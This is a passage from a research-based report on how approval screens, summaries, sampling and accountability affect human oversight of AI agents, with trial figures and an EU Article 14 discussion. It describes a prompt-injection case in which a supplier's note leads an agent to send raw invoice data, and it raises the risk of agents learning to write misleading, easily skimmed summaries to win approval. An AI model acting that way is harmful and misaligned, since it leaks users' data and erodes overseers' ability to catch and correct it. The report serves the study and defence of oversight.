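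| Named responsibility | Underweighting and low inspection effort | Borrowed from flight simulation; one AI experiment measured feelings of responsibility |

### Exact details and the steps behind them

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". An attacker's instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file and ask permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so nobody could tell from the request alone that sending the file breaks the user's rule.

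Each participant used one screen and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action, including the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
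| The same facts, with a statement linking the earlier steps to the request | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came with the added facts, as expected if information loss was the main problem. The last screen only arranged the facts better, by pointing out that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. After adjustment, people using this screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer harmful requests than people using the log, but the interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 more. With 20 people per screen, chance could explain any single step in the table, though probably not the whole fall from 55% to 24%.

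People also refused more harmless requests when they had more information. These refusals matter more outside the trial, because most overseers see far fewer harmful requests than the volunteers did. If 200 clean-ups a day included two harmful ones, and people made errors at the same rates as in the trial, the best screen would stop about 0.6 more harmful clean-ups a day than the short description would. At $6,000 each, that would prevent about $3,700 of damage. It would also lead to about 12 more needless refusals, which would lose about $460 in savings at $40 each. The best screen would be worth having in this case, but not if a typical accident cost only $500.

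The trial did not test whether overseers give harm more weight when they know who will suffer it, nor did it separate reversible actions from irreversible ones. Reversibility should matter a great deal under the approval rule. If the company could restore the tax papers from a backup for $100, the expected harm of a clean-up falls from $60 to $1, and a neutral overseer approves.

In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, one unrequested action was to "permanently delete" an old work timesheet. People who reviewed every action approved it 35% of the time, as often as they approved $12 of travel insurance. The warning that the deletion was permanent did not make them especially cautious, perhaps because few people would miss an old timesheet.

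### Showing the whole record

More detail helps overseers only if they can find what matters in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that used a web browser. The screen showed the agent's plan, a description of each action and regular screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, a participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to a pizza order and believed it, although the browser showed only two.

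The researchers then designed a screen that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found errors faster with it, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. These estimates are rough because the group was small, but they show why a company should not judge a display by how quickly people review or how sure they feel.

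Showing a summary beside the live record can also split people's attention. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that when participants had to follow both an agent's written plan and its live actions, they concentrated on working out what it was doing. This made them more likely to miss manipulative features of the web pages it visited.

Staged disclosure avoids some of this load by showing details only when the overseer asks for them. Content moderators used removable blurs well, but an overseer who sees a reassuring summary has less reason to ask for the details.

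The details should therefore be quick to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. Reviewers couldn't quickly check a button's list of 1,240 file names, but they might be able to check a list of a dozen sub-folders, including "tax", with owners and file counts.

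Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar measure called batch review. The agent finishes a logical unit of work, then shows all the changes together so the overseer can judge related actions in context. For deletions, the agent would need to work on a copy first, or the review would come too late. Like the other measures in their position paper, batch review draws on earlier research, but they did not test it.

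### Sampling, and three months of real oversight

When a system does more than anyone can read, a company can choose some cases for full review. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who spent three months overseeing such a system, an AI learning assistant that helped 159 statistics students with exercises. The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant. Each tutor had to read at least five of the students' anonymous conversations a week and write feedback on the assistant's behaviour.

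The tutors found the work repetitive, and one said it was "like a chore". They also doubted that their feedback made any difference. In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes.

| Change | What happened |
|---|---|
| A filter for choosing which conversations to review | Tutors valued it, because they could choose more interesting cases |
| A page for sharing cases with other tutors | Tutors valued it, and one said it created "a sense of community" |
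| Comments on the tutors' own feedback | Useful, but tutors wanted them more often |
| Saving a case for later | Tutors discussed it little, though one used it to raise cases with colleagues |
| Messages to students | Tutors used them to correct problems directly, but did not feel much closer to students |
| One revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback | Tutors saw more purpose in the work, but wanted continuous changes |

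Of the features in the study, the messages were the closest thing to a remedy for distance. They may have done little because the students were anonymous and could not reply. After the changes, only one tutor rated the oversight work as more connected to other people than before, and the rest rated it the same or lower. Faas and colleagues suggest that the new features may have made tutors more aware of the contact they lacked.

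The study is better evidence about what makes oversight bearable than about what makes it accurate, because it did not measure whether tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes. The tutors also used the new features for only about three weeks.

One tutor in the study also noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation and its opposite in another, because nobody had decided how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues concluded that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree but cannot supply the missing standard. Someone similarly has to decide when a file in the shared folder is "stale".

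How a company chooses its sample depends on its purpose. If tutors pick the conversations that interest them, the company cannot use their findings to estimate how often the assistant goes wrong overall. A random sample allows that estimate but prevents little harm. If two of 200 clean-ups a day were harmful, an overseer who fully reviewed ten at random would come across a harmful one about once every ten days. To prevent harm, the company would do better to select the riskiest requests, such as deletions with no backup.

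### What a count leaves out

In the shared-folder example, the dashboard counter read "1,240 actions completed, 0 errors". The zero means only that no command failed. The agent may have deleted every file successfully, including the ones it should have kept.

Such counts would be more informative if displays also showed the total number checked. "No problems in ten clean-ups checked" is weak reassurance, because a system that caused harm in a quarter of clean-ups would still pass ten random checks about 6% of the time. "No problems in 200 checked" makes a harm rate above about 1.5% unlikely.

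Denominators can also show how severely an action affects one person. If the agent is about to delete 212 of the accountant's 215 files, the proportion is more alarming than the number. But a proportion can also hide harm, since 1,240 files are only 0.06% of a company's two million. A display should therefore show both the number and the proportion. None of the trials described here tested whether showing both improves decisions.

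Assessing overseers' own records also requires knowing how many harmful requests they received. Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call canaries, and counting how many each overseer catches. An overseer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also suggest tracking whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. These measures would mean closer surveillance of employees, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that a company could use the data to judge employees' performance instead of supporting them.

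### Making people stop and think

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which means designing screens so that people have to think before they accept an AI's advice. For example, they might have to commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Participants relied on wrong advice less with these designs than with screens that only added an explanation, but they rated the most effective designs lowest. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

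Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* describes a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence with recommendations from an AI. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from those recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking, who may need help most.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to AI oversight, in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Some people answered questions about the assumptions behind each plan, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and the rest had no prompt.

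People who considered the assumptions accepted faulty work least often, but the difference was statistically significant only against the what-if group, not against the group with no prompt. But in a second analysis, which allowed for differences between people and between tasks, the odds of judging the work correctly were less than half as high with the assumptions prompt as with none. It is therefore unclear whether the assumptions prompt helps. Participants found the what-if prompt more helpful, although more of them accepted faulty work after using it, so their preferences were a poor guide to choosing a design.

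Mitchell and colleagues suggest asking overseers what assumption their approval depends on. In the clean-up, this might lead an overseer to wonder how the agent knows that nobody needs the files. A pause alone would do less, because an overseer who has only a one-line summary would spend it rereading that line. Pausing for ten seconds before each of 200 approvals would also add 33 minutes to the day. Writing rules in advance is another way to make overseers form a first judgement, but Yan's participants who did so later approved more unrequested actions than the other groups.

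### Putting a name to the decision

If an interface creates a moral buffer by making the computer seem to be in charge, telling people that they must answer for the outcome might remove that buffer. Cummings describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) in which people using a flight simulator had to justify their strategies and results. They showed less automation bias, following wrong advice less often and missing fewer problems that the computer had not reported, and they performed better overall. They may have given harm more weight or just checked the instruments more often.

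Naming someone as responsible may have little effect if they feel they have no choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos of a delivery drone and had seconds to choose a response when something went wrong. An AI left them six, four, two or one of the possible actions. People with one action felt less responsible for a crash than the others did. Those with two felt about as responsible as those with six.

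The people offered one action could also reject it, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions. An approval prompt offers much the same choice between the agent's action and no action. The comparison is imperfect because rejecting the action could not save the drone, while refusing a deletion keeps the files safe. Still, the result is a reason to offer a second action, such as moving the files to an archive. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest showing several options before a consequential step.

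Elish (2019) describes the danger of naming one person as responsible. That person can end up in a "moral crumple zone", where a human operator takes the blame for an accident that was not entirely in their control. An employee who has eight seconds and a misleading summary to review each clean-up would be in this position. Spreading responsibility also has a drawback, because people tend to put in less effort when they work as a group. Cummings therefore suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision.

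Mitchell and colleagues also recommend an overseer who does not gain from approval. Such a gain would raise *b* in the approval rule.

### The clean-up on four displays

Suppose a company's agents propose 200 clean-ups a day, each like the one that includes the accountant's tax papers. The table compares four displays. The times for the summaries come from Yan's experiment (about eight seconds per decision) and from Hossain and colleagues' best screen (33 seconds). The times for the count (two seconds) and the full list (one second per file) are assumptions.

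| Display | What an overseer could catch | What an overseer could not catch | Time for 200 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count: "1,240 actions completed, 0 errors" | An unusually large job, or commands that failed | Whose files they were, or anything in time to save it | 7 minutes |
| Summary: "Remove stale temporary files (38 GB)" | A clean-up that nobody wanted | The tax papers, or the agent's mistake in calling them stale | 27 minutes |
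| Summary with owners and reversibility: "Delete 1,240 files (38 GB), including 212 of the accountant's 215. No backup." | A permanent loss of nearly all the accountant's files | One needed file among many useless ones, or a mistake about the owner or backup | 1 hour 50 minutes |
| Full list with locations, dates and owners | Any file whose details give it away | A needed file with an uninformative name, or whether a backup exists | 69 hours |

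Reading the full lists would take almost nine full-time employees, even without rereading, but it could still be worthwhile. If an hour of staff time costs $60, reading one list costs about $21. If checking reveals every harmful clean-up, it is worth $39.60 per clean-up to a neutral overseer, or about $19 more than the reading costs.

The summary with owners and reversibility costs about 55 cents to read. Suppose it fails to reveal the harm in one harmful clean-up out of ten. On average, the overseer gains $39.60 per clean-up from the safe ones and loses $5.96 from the one in a thousand that is harmful and gets through. Subtracting the reading cost leaves about $33 per clean-up, much more than the full list leaves. The summary would have to miss about two thirds of the harmful clean-ups to be worth nothing.

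These sums assume that overseers act correctly on what they read, that the summary never raises a false alarm, and that every accident costs $6,000. A company could combine the displays by showing the third display for every clean-up and also opening the full list, grouped by folder, when there is no backup.

### Objections to showing harm

A display that shows some people more vividly than others can lead overseers to give those people's losses too much weight. Suppose the screen shows a photograph of the accountant but only a count of the customers whose records are at risk. An overseer who gives the accountant's loss double weight would refuse a $40 saving once the accountant's expected loss passed $20, yet might accept a larger loss to the customers. Amit and Greene found a similar imbalance when people visualized the person who would die more than those who would be saved. Owners' names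 and a note about backups carry less of this risk than faces do.

Some displays could also distress overseers. This is a small concern when they review file clean-ups but a large one when they review violence or abuse. Trials of blurred images showed that hiding details does not reliably protect reviewers. The evidence for adding faces is also weak, because the study that put patients' photographs beside their scans had no proper comparison.

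Even a useful warning may stop working once people have seen it hundreds of times. Hossain and colleagues' participants made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were harmful. The researchers warn that when harmful requests are rare, the main danger is that people get used to the screen. If 200 notices all contain "cannot be undone", the phrase no longer helps anyone tell the requests apart.

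The most serious objection is that the notice may be wrong. An agent that mistakes the tax folder for rubbish will describe it as rubbish. Hossain and colleagues used separate software to record the agent's actions and trace where each file came from, instead of relying on the agent's account. In a test without human participants, this software flagged 107 of 120 harmful steps, missed seven and marked six as unknown. It flagged 69 of 80 steps that were harmful only because of earlier actions, but 51 of 80 when parts of the record were missing.

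The volunteers saw only correct statements, so the trial cannot show whether people would notice a false one. Hossain and colleagues say researchers should test this next. They also found that the software could prevent much of the harm without a human reviewer. When it blocked any action it flagged or could not assess, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacks instead of 52. The agent also completed 100 harmless tasks instead of 104.

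Mitchell and colleagues describe how notices might get worse over time. If a company trains an agent to win approval from tired overseers, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. They recommend regularly comparing the agent's summaries with the raw record of what it did.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include those that employers use to screen job applicants. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, guard against automation bias and interpret the system's outputs. They must also be able to step in and to disregard, override or reverse those outputs.

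The article does not prescribe any of the seven designs. It does not require a screen to name the people an action affects or to list the underlying items beside a summary. A company therefore has to show that its own display makes effective oversight possible. A stop button alone would not be enough, because an overseer who sees only a misleading summary has no reason to press it. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it.

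Companies do not yet have to comply. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that tidies a company's shared folder would probably fall into neither group.
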